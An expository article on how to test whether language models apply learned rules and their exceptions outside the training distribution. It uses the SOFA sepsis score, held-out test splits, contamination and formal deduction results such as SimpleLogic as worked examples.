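# Do language models apply learned inference rules and their exceptions outside the training distribution?

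## Rules, exceptions and training distributions

An inference rule is an if-then statement that determines a conclusion when its premises hold. Many rules have exceptions, conditions that replace the usual conclusion with another. A large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, can learn both from worked examples. Developers train it on thousands of cases with the steps written out, and it then writes out the same kind of steps for new cases. The question is whether the model still applies the rule and its exceptions when the new cases differ from the training examples. A model that has only learned patterns in those examples may give the same answers as one that has learned the rule, as long as the new cases resemble the old ones.

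Language models appear able to apply learned rules and their exceptions to cases that differ slightly from their training data. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Training and Evaluation of Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, trained a small model on a scoring rule from intensive care and found no drop in performance when the exceptions depended on diagnosis codes absent from the training examples. However, those codes belonged to the same classes of disease as the training codes, and the researchers limit their claim to the artificial scheme they built. Earlier studies they review found that models solved the individual steps of a problem but failed to combine them correctly, especially when problems were more complex than those in training. Any answer therefore has to specify how the new cases differ from the training data.

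### One patient and six organ scores

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction that results from an infection. Intensive-care doctors measure organ dysfunction with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), a score that dates from the 1990s. It gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points by comparing the worst values over 24 hours with a set of thresholds, then adds the points for a total between 0 and 24. The table lists the thresholds, which Staniek and colleagues reproduce. They also appear in *The SOFA score*, an article on the score's use in clinical trials. The last column shows the values of a 75-year-old man from Staniek and colleagues' data.

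| Organ system | Measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | The patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | under 6 | 11: 2 points |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg); from 2 points up, supporting drugs (µg/kg/min) | 70 or more | under 70 | dopamine up to 5, or any dobutamine | dopamine over 5, or adrenaline or noradrenaline up to 0.1 | dopamine over 15, or adrenaline or noradrenaline over 0.1 | 55, no drugs: 1 point |
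| Lungs | Oxygen pressure in arterial blood divided by the oxygen fraction of inhaled air (mmHg) | 400 or more | under 400 | under 300 | under 200, ventilated | under 100, ventilated | 200: 2 points |
| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per µl) | 150 or more | under 150 | under 100 | under 50 | under 20 | 310: 0 points |
| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dl) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | over 12.0 | 1: 0 points |
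| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dl) or daily urine output | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or urine under 500 ml | over 5.0, or urine under 200 ml | 0.4 and 1,095 ml: 0 points |

"If the coma scale total lies between 10 and 12, the brain score is 2" is a rule, and "This man's total is 11, so his brain score is 2" is an instance of it. Staniek and colleagues class such rules as deductive because the conclusion follows with certainty from the rule and the fact about the man. A forecast of tomorrow's blood pressure from today's is inductive in their terms, since its premises make the conclusion only probable.

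Even a numerical rule can leave some values uncovered. In MSD Manuals' *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, one creatinine band runs from 3.5 to 4.9 and the next starts above 5.0, so a value of exactly 5.0 has no creatinine score. Whoever writes the program that scores the training examples decides which score it gets, and the model learns from the result.

Dialysis supplies an exception. A dialysis machine clears creatinine from the blood, so a patient whose kidneys have failed can have an unremarkable creatinine value and, by the thresholds, a misleadingly low score. Staniek and colleagues include a clause for this: a patient on renal replacement therapy (dialysis and related treatments) gets a kidney score of 4, whatever the measurements. If the man in the table were on dialysis, his kidney score would go from 0 to 4 and his total from 5 to 9. (In their own illustration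 he also has a lymphoma and chronic liver disease, which raise two further organ scores and bring the total to 15.)

An exception can be rewritten as a rule with a longer premise. "If creatinine is under 1.2, urine output is at least 500 ml and the patient is not on dialysis, the kidney score is 0" needs no exception. The score's own history includes a similar change. *SOFA-2 represents meaningful progress toward a more inclusive and equitable global sepsis* reports that doctors used to score patients on chronic dialysis by local practice or their own judgment. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) then revised the score in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, and dialysis for kidney failure now earns 4 points by rule. The word "exception" is still useful for a case in which the usual premises hold but the usual conclusion fails. A model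 that has learned only the thresholds will get those cases wrong, and more practice with the thresholds will not help.

The SOFA score feeds into a further rule. Under Sepsis-3, the consensus definition of 2016, which *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* adopt, doctors diagnose sepsis when a patient has a confirmed or suspected infection and the SOFA score rises acutely by at least 2 points. Staniek and colleagues compare one 24-hour period with the next:

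sepsis = suspected infection AND (SOFA on day 2 − SOFA on day 1 ≥ 2)

The man's doctors suspect an infection. On day 2 his urine output falls to 150 ml, which scores 4 kidney points by the ordinary thresholds. His other five scores don't change, so his total rises from 5 to 9 and the rule yields sepsis. If the same man were on dialysis on both days, his kidney score would be 4 on each day, his total would stay at 9, and the rule would yield no sepsis. A model that missed the dialysis exception on day 1 would calculate a rise from 5 to 9 and wrongly diagnose sepsis.

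### How the examples reach the model

Pretraining sets a language model's internal parameters by training it to predict the next word in a very large body of general text, which may well include descriptions of SOFA. Fine-tuning continues the training on examples of one task. Staniek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 15,000 patient records, each followed by the complete written scoring and the verdict on sepsis. For comparison, they gave several models a one-shot prompt, which contains instructions and a single worked example and does not change the parameters. The instructions included the SOFA table.

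The fine-tuning records contain only individual cases, with no explicit statement that a coma scale total of 10 to 12 gives 2 points or that dialysis gives 4. A model that follows either rule after fine-tuning must have generalised from those cases or learned the rule in pretraining. Pretraining is a more plausible source for the published thresholds than for an exception that the experimenters added.

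### In and out of distribution

Training examples come from a particular source, such as one hospital's records over a span of years, with a certain mix of patients. Statisticians describe such a source as a probability distribution. New inputs are in-distribution (ID) when they come from the same source in the same proportions, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they differ from the training examples in some stated respect. Being new does not by itself make a patient OOD. Staniek and colleagues divided 44,858 intensive-care stays so that no patient appeared in both the training and the test data, but all the stays came from one database, so their main test is an ID test. The label "OOD" is not very informative by itself, because inputs can differ in hospital, length, wording or diagnosis codes, and sometimes the correct answers differ as well.

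The distribution of inputs x and correct outputs y factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), which separates a change in the inputs from a change in the answers. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is the probability of each output given that input. For a deterministic rule such as SOFA, P(y|x) is 1 for the correct score and 0 for every other score.

*Generalization vs. Specialization under Concept Shift* (2024) defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on data from a general intensive-care unit, where most patients are awake, and then uses it in a neurosurgical unit, where most have coma scale totals under 9. Low totals are more common in the neurosurgical unit, but a total of 7 still gives 3 points.

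A rule change alters P(y|x). For example, Ryoo (2025) points out in *Updated Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 score* that a coma scale total of 9 gave 3 points under the original SOFA and gives 2 under SOFA-2. This kind of change is usually called concept shift, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) also applies that term to new categories of objects, and some writers use it for any change of distribution. "Rule change" is narrower and fits the cases here better.

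The distinction is clear only where training and test inputs overlap. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the standard measure of a change in P(y|x) is ill-defined when the two sets of inputs do not match. In the example, if no training patient had a coma scale total of 3, the training data contain no score to compare with the test score for that total. For SOFA, the published table determines the correct score. For an exception that experimenters invented, only their specification determines the correct answer, and the examples may not contain enough information for a model to infer the exception.

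No model can follow an unannounced rule change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no inductive learning method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels, and that coping with such changes requires further learning, for instance from new labelled examples. If a model trained on the original SOFA gives 3 points for a coma scale total of 9, and the examiner is marking by SOFA-2, the error is poor evidence that the model failed to learn a rule. But if the prompt names the version, the version is part of the input x, one longer rule covers both scores, and the examiner is testing whether the model uses that part of the input.

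Hospitals face the same ambiguity. Research that applies Sepsis-3 relies on the original score, and Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025), in *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, recommend scoring under both versions during the transition. The online calculator MDCalc includes a warning in its *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* against using the revision in place of the original. The two versions often give the same total, so a model can use the wrong one without the error showing. The man in the table scores 5 under either, if his urine output was steady through the day. Among 289,000 American patients, Ranzani and colleagues found the same total under both versions in 49%, a lower one under SOFA-2 in 40% and a higher one in 11%. A model that still applied the old thresholds, and did so perfectly, would get about half of the new totals right. Averages can hide even more of the differences.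 Ono, Uchino and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, scored 134,528 Japanese admissions both ways and obtained mean totals of 5.64 and 5.81, although many individual patients' kidney scores had risen or fallen.

### A lookup table, a shortcut or the rule

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives the right kidney score for every patient in its training data. At least three explanations of what it has learned are consistent with these results.

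The model may have stored a lookup table, a list of inputs with their outputs, such as a score of 0 for creatinine 0.4 and urine output 1,095 ml. For values that are not on the list, it either has no answer or uses the nearest entry, which will sometimes give the wrong score close to a threshold. How well a table can replace the rule depends on the number of possible inputs. The coma scale has only 13 possible totals, from 3 to 15, so a table with 13 correct entries gives the same scores as the brain rule. Six organ scores of 0 to 4 can combine in 5⁶ = 15,625 ways. Staniek and colleagues' fine-tuning set has fewer records than that, and common combinations must recur many times in it, so a memorised list of sums would lack some combinations that a model could score by addition.

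A shortcut is a simpler pattern that gives the right answers on the training data but is not the rule. Imagine training records in which creatinine alone always sufficed for the correct kidney score, because nobody's urine output collapsed while creatinine stayed low. A model could then ignore urine altogether. For the man's first day it would write 0, correctly. For his second day, with creatinine still at 0.4 and only 150 ml of urine, it would write 0 again, and the correct score is 4. (His record serves as a sample of Staniek and colleagues' own fine-tuning data, so this particular shortcut would have cost their model something in training.)

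A model can also learn a shortcut instead of the exception itself. Dialysis is the only therapy on Staniek and colleagues' list of exceptions drawn from clinical practice, and it is recorded in a stock sentence saying that the patient "has ongoing RRT therapy". A model that gave a kidney score of 4 whenever a record mentioned an ongoing therapy would make no mistake on such records, but it would be wrong about a patient with ongoing chemotherapy and healthy kidneys.

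The model may instead have learned the rule, in which case it gives the score that follows from the thresholds and the exception for any creatinine value, urine output and dialysis status, including combinations that never occurred in training. This describes the model's behavior over a stated range of inputs and does not require anything like an if-then sentence inside the network. A model may also handle different parts of the task in different ways. For example, it might add correctly, score the brain from a complete table and take a shortcut on the kidneys.

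Ordinary test accuracy, the share of right answers on fresh ID cases, may not distinguish between these accounts. An ID test draws its inputs x from the same distribution as the training data, so a shortcut s has accuracy 1 − P(s(x) ≠ r(x)), where r is the rule and P is the probability under that distribution. If the shortcut and the rule disagree on one patient in a thousand, a test set of 3,000, the size Staniek and colleagues used, will contain about three such patients, and the shortcut will score about 0.999.

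Much cruder patterns also do well when one answer is much more common than the others. In the million admissions for which Ranzani and colleagues could compute complete scores, about 88% had a liver score of 0 under the original thresholds, with missing values counted as 0. A model that always wrote 0 for the liver would therefore be right about 88% of the time without using bilirubin. The imbalance is greater for sepsis. Only 7.3% of Staniek and colleagues' test cases are septic, so a model that always answered "no sepsis" would have an accuracy of 0.927 but detect no septic patients.

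A larger test set of the same kind would measure these accuracies more precisely but would not resolve the difficulty. To tell the accounts apart, a test needs inputs on which their answers differ, and ID data may contain few or none. For the creatinine shortcut, the answers differ on the man's second day but not on his first.

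## How a test split can tell a learned rule from a memorised pattern

A test split divides the available cases into one part for training and another for testing, and an experimenter can choose the division so that a rule and its alternatives give different answers on the test part. The rules in *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a study of confirmation bias in language models, illustrate this. They concern three numbers and come in groups of four, such as "all even", "each divides the next", "exactly two equal" and "at least one even". The triple (2, 2, 4) satisfies all four, so a model that accepts it could be following any of them, and testing more triples of this kind would not show which. The triple (2, 4, 8) satisfies every rule except "exactly two equal", so a model that accepts it cannot be following that one.

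The same holds for the kidney score. The table lists the scores that the rule, the therapy shortcut and the thresholds alone would give a man with a creatinine of 0.4. His urine output is 1,095 ml in every row except the last.

| Record | Rule with dialysis exception | Any ongoing therapy gives 4 | Thresholds alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No therapy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dialysis | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Chemotherapy | 0 | 4 | 0 |
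| Chemotherapy, urine output 150 ml | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Patients like those in the top and bottom rows can't distinguish the learned rule from the two alternatives, however many the test contains. A correct answer on the dialysis record rules out a model that uses only the thresholds, and a correct answer on the first chemotherapy record rules out one that uses the therapy shortcut. The test needs both records because each alternative gets one of them right.

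*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) states the principle mathematically. For two candidate rules h and h′, the disagreement region is the set of inputs x with h(x) ≠ h′(x). A learner that has seen no example from this region cannot tell which of the two rules produced its training labels. Let p be the smallest probability, over all pairs of candidates, that a random input falls in their disagreement region. With fewer than 1/(2p) random examples, any learning method has at least a 1/4 probability of failing to identify the correct rule for at least one choice of that rule among the candidates.

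Their illustration compares two rules about a pair of binary numbers, "the left is at least as large as the right" and "the left is larger". Both are simple, and both answer yes about half the time. They differ only when the numbers are equal, which happens about once in a million random pairs of 20-digit binary numbers, so half a million random examples are too few to tell the rules apart reliably. The theorem concerns training, but a tester who draws cases at random has the same problem and can easily solve it by picking two equal numbers on purpose. In the SOFA score, the corresponding rules are "platelets under 150" and "platelets of 150 or under", and only a patient with a count of exactly 150 can distinguish them.

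### Building the split

To test whether a model applies the dialysis exception only to dialysis, an experimenter first lists the other rules the model might have learned and what each predicts, since these determine what to hold out. If one of those rules is "any ongoing therapy gives 4", the test set must include patients on another therapy, such as chemotherapy. The experimenter then removes from the training data every record that mentions chemotherapy.

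The remaining training data should still support the rule. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, call a test fair only if the training data suffice for the generalisation it requires. If dialysis were the only therapy in the training data, a model that gave chemotherapy patients 4 points would have drawn a conclusion that its examples allowed. Training records of patients on antibiotics or physiotherapy, scored by the ordinary thresholds, would supply the missing evidence.

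Researchers disagree about how much the training data must show for a test to be fair. Under Geiger and colleagues' formal definition, a fair training set shows every intermediate step with every kind of input to that step, so that even a learner that only stores what it sees has met them all. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) agree that this is enough for fairness but argue that it isn't necessary, because people understand sentence structures they have never met before. The disagreement mostly affects how to interpret failures, since a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model can't learn a rule if the training data leave that rule ambiguous.

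Only the held-out feature should change. Real chemotherapy patients differ from dialysis patients in age, platelet count and probably the length of their notes, and any of these differences could cause a drop in the score. It is cleaner to edit a dialysis patient's record, replacing the sentence about dialysis with one about chemotherapy and leaving every measurement alone.

Some metrics also depend on how common positive cases are in the test set. One is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive verdicts that are right) and sensitivity (the share of true cases found). A model that detects 90% of septic patients and clears 99% of the others has an F1 of 0.89 when 7.3% of patients are septic and 0.94 when 30% are. If the share of septic patients differed between the two test sets, the F1 scores would differ even if the model behaved identically on both.

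The next step is to check the test for remaining shortcuts. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found one in a test of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. One benchmark pairs an image's correct caption with a caption that swaps the attributes, such as "black dog, white cat" for "white dog, black cat". The researchers used a large collection of captioned images as a stand-in for the training data. They found that 79.8% of the correct captions shared pairings of attribute and object with this collection, compared with 41.8% of the swapped captions. A model could therefore often choose the correct caption by favouring familiar pairings, without using the image. When Peng and colleagues kept only the items without this imbalance, the ranking of the competing methods changed.

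The most direct check is to write the shortcut as a small program and run it on the test set. If the shortcut "any ongoing therapy gives 4" scores 95%, at most 5% of the items can distinguish a model that uses it from one that learned the rule.

Finally, the experimenter scores the model on an ID set and the OOD set with the same metric, preferably after several training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, repeating the training from hundreds of random starting points. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did poorly, so a single run could have come from either. Single-layer networks failed at 40 digits however wide they were, despite perfect accuracy on the lengths they had trained on.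 Larger pretrained models may vary less. In a related experiment on multiple-choice questions, the runs of a model with 0.5 billion parameters split into two clusters, while a model with 1.5 billion learned the task every time from the same mix of data.

### What a pass excludes

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) reviews 449 papers containing 619 generalisation experiments and builds a taxonomy from them, known as GenBench. The taxonomy classifies an experiment by its motivation, the type of generalisation, the type of shift in the data, the source of that shift, and the stages of training or testing between which the shift occurs. One of its categories is "assumed shift", for studies that claim to test generalisation without checking how their test data differ from the training data. The taxonomy is useful for describing a test,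 but what a pass proves depends on what the experimenter held out.

**New cases** from the same source make the weakest test. Passing it rules out that the model only memorised whole records, but little else. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a gain on new cases can be. They fine-tuned an open model, Olmo 3, on half the problems of a reasoning benchmark called MuSR. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the unseen half, but stayed flat on a related benchmark, a pattern they call shallow generalisation. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the model scored near chance on the related benchmark (28%, with random guessing at about 24%) and may have been unable to improve there for other reasons.

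**New members of a known category** test whether the model has only stored a list. *COGS* (2020) introduced a dataset in which models translate English sentences into logical formulas. In training, "hedgehog" occurs only as the subject of a sentence, but in the test it appears as the object. To succeed, a model must treat "hedgehog" as it treats other nouns, which it could not do from a list of the positions where it had seen each noun. Small models trained from scratch do well at this, often with close to 100% accuracy.

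Passing the test does not show how the model recognises the category. It may use a surface cue, such as the opening characters shared by ICD codes of one class. Passing also does not show how the model would handle categories wholly absent from training. This second limit applies to the held-out codes of Staniek and colleagues, which all come from known classes.

Two experiments that hold out the same kind of item can still differ in difficulty, because the number of training examples also matters. In *COGS*, raising that number from one to 100 for each held-out word significantly improved performance for all three models tested.

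If a model succeeds on **new combinations** of familiar parts, it can't be relying on a memorised table of combinations. An experimenter could include every organ score from 0 to 4 in training but hold out certain sets of six scores for the test. Moisio and colleagues describe a measure for checking such splits, which Keysers and colleagues proposed in 2020. It rates from 0 to 1 how much the frequencies of the parts differ between training and test, and does the same separately for the combinations. A good split has a low value for the parts and a high value for the combinations.

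Models can perform very differently on new combinations of words and new combinations of whole structures. In another task from the COGS data, phrases such as "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training but as subjects in the test ("The pizza in the oven burned"). The small models scored 0%. Earlier researchers concluded that this kind of network is poor at combining structures. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, argue instead that the task is at fault because its training data leave the intended generalization ambiguous or even contradict it.

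Moisio and colleagues argue from their experiments that the variety of the training data matters. Adding phrases like "a man painting the spaceship" as both subjects and objects raised accuracy on the held-out structure from 0% to 32%, while adding them only as subjects raised it to just 0.2%. The difference suggests that the models needed to see several kinds of noun phrase used interchangeably. Adding 60% more sentences of the old kinds did not help. In that test, which used a slightly different format, accuracy was 1.7%, compared with a baseline of 2.1%.

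In one variant of this experiment, the new phrases had the same logical form as the held-out ones, and accuracy rose to 84%. But the training data then in effect contained the held-out structure with different words, so the test only covered new examples of a familiar structure. Anyone who builds splits risks creating the same overlap.

**Longer or deeper chains** in the test set rule out procedures that work only up to the training length. Zhao and colleagues' single-layer networks had learned such a procedure, and no test at the trained lengths would have exposed it. A model that passes at 40 digits may still fail at 80. Depth and length are also hard to separate. *COGS* reports poor results on deeply nested sentences and notes that these also tend to be longer. The SOFA score always has six organ scores and one sum, so a longer test would have to extend the task in another way, for example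 by following a patient over five days when the training examples cover two.

Changing **the wording** tests whether the model depends on a fixed phrase. If every training record says "has ongoing RRT therapy", a test record could say that the patient is on haemodialysis. A correct score would then rule out a match on the letters "RRT", but not the other rival explanations, because the underlying case is the same. Spiesberger and colleagues found that training on reworded versions of MuSR problems raised accuracy about as much as training on exact copies, so rewording a problem does not necessarily make it a new one. A failure is also ambiguous, since the model might know the rule but not the synonym.

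**New rules** test more generally whether training has taught the model to work with rules it has not practised. *Failing to Falsify* assigns four of its ten groups of rules to training, two to validation and four to testing. A model that had learned only the training rules would fail on the test groups. But the groups are similar. For example, "at least one even" is a training rule and "at least one odd" is a test rule, so a model that passes may still fail on rules of a different form.

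**Changed rules** separate application from recall most clearly. For example, the prompt might state that dialysis gives 3 kidney points in this hospital. A model that answers 3 is not reciting the usual exception. But the change has to be stated in the prompt, as it would with the two SOFA versions, so a correct answer shows that the model can follow a stated rule. It does not show whether the model could have learned the same rule from examples.

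### Gaps, mixtures and small samples

The generalisation gap is a subtraction:

gap = ID score − OOD score

A near-zero gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores suggests that a model has learned the rule only if both scores are high and a shortcut or memorised pattern would fail on the OOD items. A model that scores 0.60 on both sets has no gap but has not learned the rule. A model that uses the therapy shortcut also has no gap if both sets contain only dialysis patients.

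An OOD set may also contain many items that are not new in the relevant respect. If a share w of the set is new, then

OOD score = (1 − w) · score on seen material + w · score on unseen material

Suppose 30% of the items in a yes-or-no test contain a held-out code, and the model gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its score is 0.7 · 1 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.85, which looks respectable even though the model is guessing on the unseen items. Reporting the score on unseen items separately avoids this problem. That score can also be recovered from the overall score as (0.85 − 0.7) / 0.3 = 0.5.

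In practice w can be very small. In the benchmark that Peng and colleagues examined, only 1.2% of the items shared no pairing with the stand-in for the training data, so a model could fail all of those items and still score 98.8%.

A perfect score raises the question of how many errors a larger test might have found. If the true error rate is p and the items are independent, the probability of seeing no error in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

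p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

In *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, Carter and Woolson (2004) derive an exact upper bound on the rate of a side effect that no patient in a small drug trial has suffered, and warn against concluding that such a drug is harmless. If none of seven patients has hearing loss, the rate is below 31% at 90% confidence. For a language model, 300 correct answers out of 300 put the error rate below about 1%, and 3,000 out of 3,000 put it below about 0.1%. Only questions that test the behaviour being measured count towards these totals. If 90 of the 3,000 questions concern patients on dialysis, a perfect score puts the error rate for dialysis patients below about 3.3%.

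When the experimenter holds out whole categories, test cases from the same category are unlikely to be independent. A model that has assigned a new code to the right class will probably get every patient with that code right, and one that has not will get most of them wrong. A hundred patients with one code are therefore closer to one observation than to a hundred. If the claim is about categories in general, the sample size is the number of categories, k. If the model passes all k, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of categories it would pass is 0.05^(1/k).

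| Held-out categories, all passed | Lower bound on the share the model would pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

The test set of *Failing to Falsify* has 80 scenarios from four groups of rules. A perfect result would put the error rate on further scenarios from those groups below about 4%. For new groups, it would support only the claim that the model can handle at least about half of them. The row for five applies to the ICD codes that Staniek and colleagues held out. These bounds also assume that the experimenter drew the categories at random from the population the claim is about. Categories picked by hand may be easier or harder than the rest, and no formula corrects for that.

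### Average accuracy and exact learning

All of these numbers describe how often a model is right. György and colleagues argue that for deductive reasoning this is the wrong standard. They favour exact learning, a notion that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988, which requires a correct answer on every permitted input. If the loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, the two standards are

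average loss = expected loss over inputs drawn from a distribution

exact-learning loss = largest loss on any permitted input

A model that makes one mistake in a million has an average loss of 0.000001 but an exact-learning loss of 1. György and colleagues show that requiring a low exact-learning loss is the same as requiring good performance under every possible distribution of inputs while the rule stays fixed, which is the most extreme form of covariate shift.

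Identifying a rule exactly can take far more data than reaching a low average error. For a simple class of rules over d yes-or-no inputs, roughly d² random examples are enough to bring the average error below 1/d, but identifying the exact rule can take on the order of 2^d examples. With 100 inputs, that is about ten thousand examples compared with more than 10³⁰.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Exactness at Inference* that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. They illustrate this with a network of twelve units trained to trace a circle. It drew a polygon with twelve corners that was close to the circle almost everywhere but rarely exactly on it. The example does not support so strong a claim for a score in whole points, where a small internal error changes the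 answer only near a threshold, but it does suggest looking for errors near those thresholds.

If learning a rule means applying it exactly, sampling cannot establish that a model has learned it. Even if the model answers 3,000 sampled questions correctly, its true error rate could still be 0.1%. An experimenter can sometimes test every value of an input, such as all 13 coma scale totals, but the rest of the patient record can still vary without limit. For creatinine and urine output, it is sensible to test both sides of every threshold, with and without dialysis, and to treat a perfect result as strong evidence over the range tested.

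### Unseen in fine-tuning, seen in pretraining

The experimenter controls the fine-tuning data but usually not the pretraining data. A code or rule that is missing from the 15,000 fine-tuning records may have occurred thousands of times in the pretraining text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar material becomes less clear as pretraining data approach the size of the internet, especially since commercial developers often do not disclose their sources. Hupkes and colleagues therefore record whether a shift lies between fine-tuning and test data or between pretraining and test data. Holding out a diagnosis code normally creates a shift between fine-tuning and test data, but the model may already have learned in pretraining which disease the code stands for and which other codes belong with it.

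Test items can leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test items, items with the same meaning, and items from the same distribution, such as another random part of the same benchmark. By the last definition, every fine-tuning experiment with an in-distribution test is contaminated. That is harmless if the claim is only that the model performs well on such data, but it undermines a claim about reasoning in general. For the cruder forms, *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews causal evidence: models' scores rose when researchers deliberately added benchmark items to the pretraining data.

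Test problems can reappear in training data in a different form, and these copies are hard to remove. Spiesberger and colleagues searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data for problems equivalent to those in two programming benchmarks. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in one benchmark and for 76% of those in the other. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these matches. They also mixed reworded MuSR problems into fine-tuning data at only four items in 10,000, which they estimated to be the natural rate, and scores on unseen MuSR problems rose by 10 to 11 points.

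One way round the problem is to use invented words. If "hedgehog" is replaced with a string of letters that occurs nowhere in the pretraining text, the model can learn about it only from the experimenter's examples. *The Validity of Evaluation Results* (2023) reports that such replacements drastically reduced the accuracy of pretrained models but did not affect models without pretraining. This suggests that some of the pretrained models' apparent skill came from earlier contact with the words. However, pretrained models may also handle strange strings badly in any position. To separate the two explanations, the test should also include the invented word in the role it had in training. If accuracy is low there too, the word itself is causing difficulty, and the new combination may not be.

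Fresh or private data directly address the leak of test items into training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes benchmarks that publish one set of items for quick experiments, keep another private, and replace items over time. Hospital records under restricted access already have some of this protection, but the published scoring rules and the ICD system do not.

Another kind of test alters familiar rules so that prior knowledge becomes a handicap. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described fictional languages to five model configurations without giving any sample output. They chose features for which familiar text patterns often favour a wrong answer. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed the description, and for most rules most models did, although ordinary phrasing still strongly influenced what they wrote. A pass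 is hard to attribute to memorised text, but a model that fails may still have understood the altered rule and reverted to the usual one.

Jabbar and colleagues argue that pretraining can resolve an ambiguity in the fine-tuning data without invalidating a test of combination. But some of the model's success may then be due to pretraining. An experimenter can measure what fine-tuning contributed by running the same test on the model before fine-tuning and comparing the results. Hupkes and colleagues say that such comparisons are easy but that few studies make them. If the experimenters invented an exception, the model before fine-tuning should do no better on it than it would by guessing or applying the ordinary rule, so any success afterwards must draw on the fine-tuning examples. The model may still rely on pretraining to recognise which new codes resemble the old ones.

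## What splits have shown in formal deduction tasks

In formal deduction tasks, the experimenter knows every rule, a program can compute the right answer to any problem, and the use of meaningless words or letters limits how much pretraining can help. Researchers have repeatedly trained language models that scored close to 100% on new ID problems but much lower on problems changed in a small, well-defined way. The results from before 2025 are dated because they come from models far smaller than current ones, but they still matter here because the researchers could often identify what a model had learned in place of the rule.

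### The same problems in different proportions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, created SimpleLogic, a class of small logic problems. Each problem gives some facts about Alice, some if-then rules and a query. For example, if Alice is smart, "smart" implies "careful", and "smart" and "careful" together imply "happy", then the query "Alice is happy" is true and its proof takes two steps. The adjectives serve only as labels, and no proof needs more than six steps. The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to read each problem and classify the query as true or false without writing any steps.

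BERT is large enough for the task. A version with parameters set by hand, so that each layer performed one round of deduction, solved every problem with a proof of up to ten steps. If a trained BERT failed on these problems, lack of capacity could not be the reason.

More than 99.99% of SimpleLogic problems have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, so drawing problems uniformly at random would have produced almost no smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote two other generators. The rules-first generator draws facts and rules at random and then works out which adjectives follow. The labels-first generator decides at random which adjectives will be true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Both can produce every problem in SimpleLogic, but with different probabilities, so switching between them is a pure covariate shift. The vocabulary, the maximum proof length and the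 rules of logic stay the same.

Each generator supplied 560,000 problems, spread evenly over proof depths from 0 to 6. The table shows BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules-first | Rules-first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules-first | Labels-first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels-first | Labels-first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
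| Labels-first | Rules-first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Altered labels-first | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, the model trained on rules-first problems has a generalisation gap of 95.5 − 57.3 = 38.2 percentage points. The labels-first model already does badly at depth 2, so proof length can't fully explain the failures. Training on both kinds of problem did not remove the weakness. The last row shows results for a slightly altered labels-first generator, in which true conclusions tended to have more alternative proofs. Accuracy on deep problems fell sharply again.

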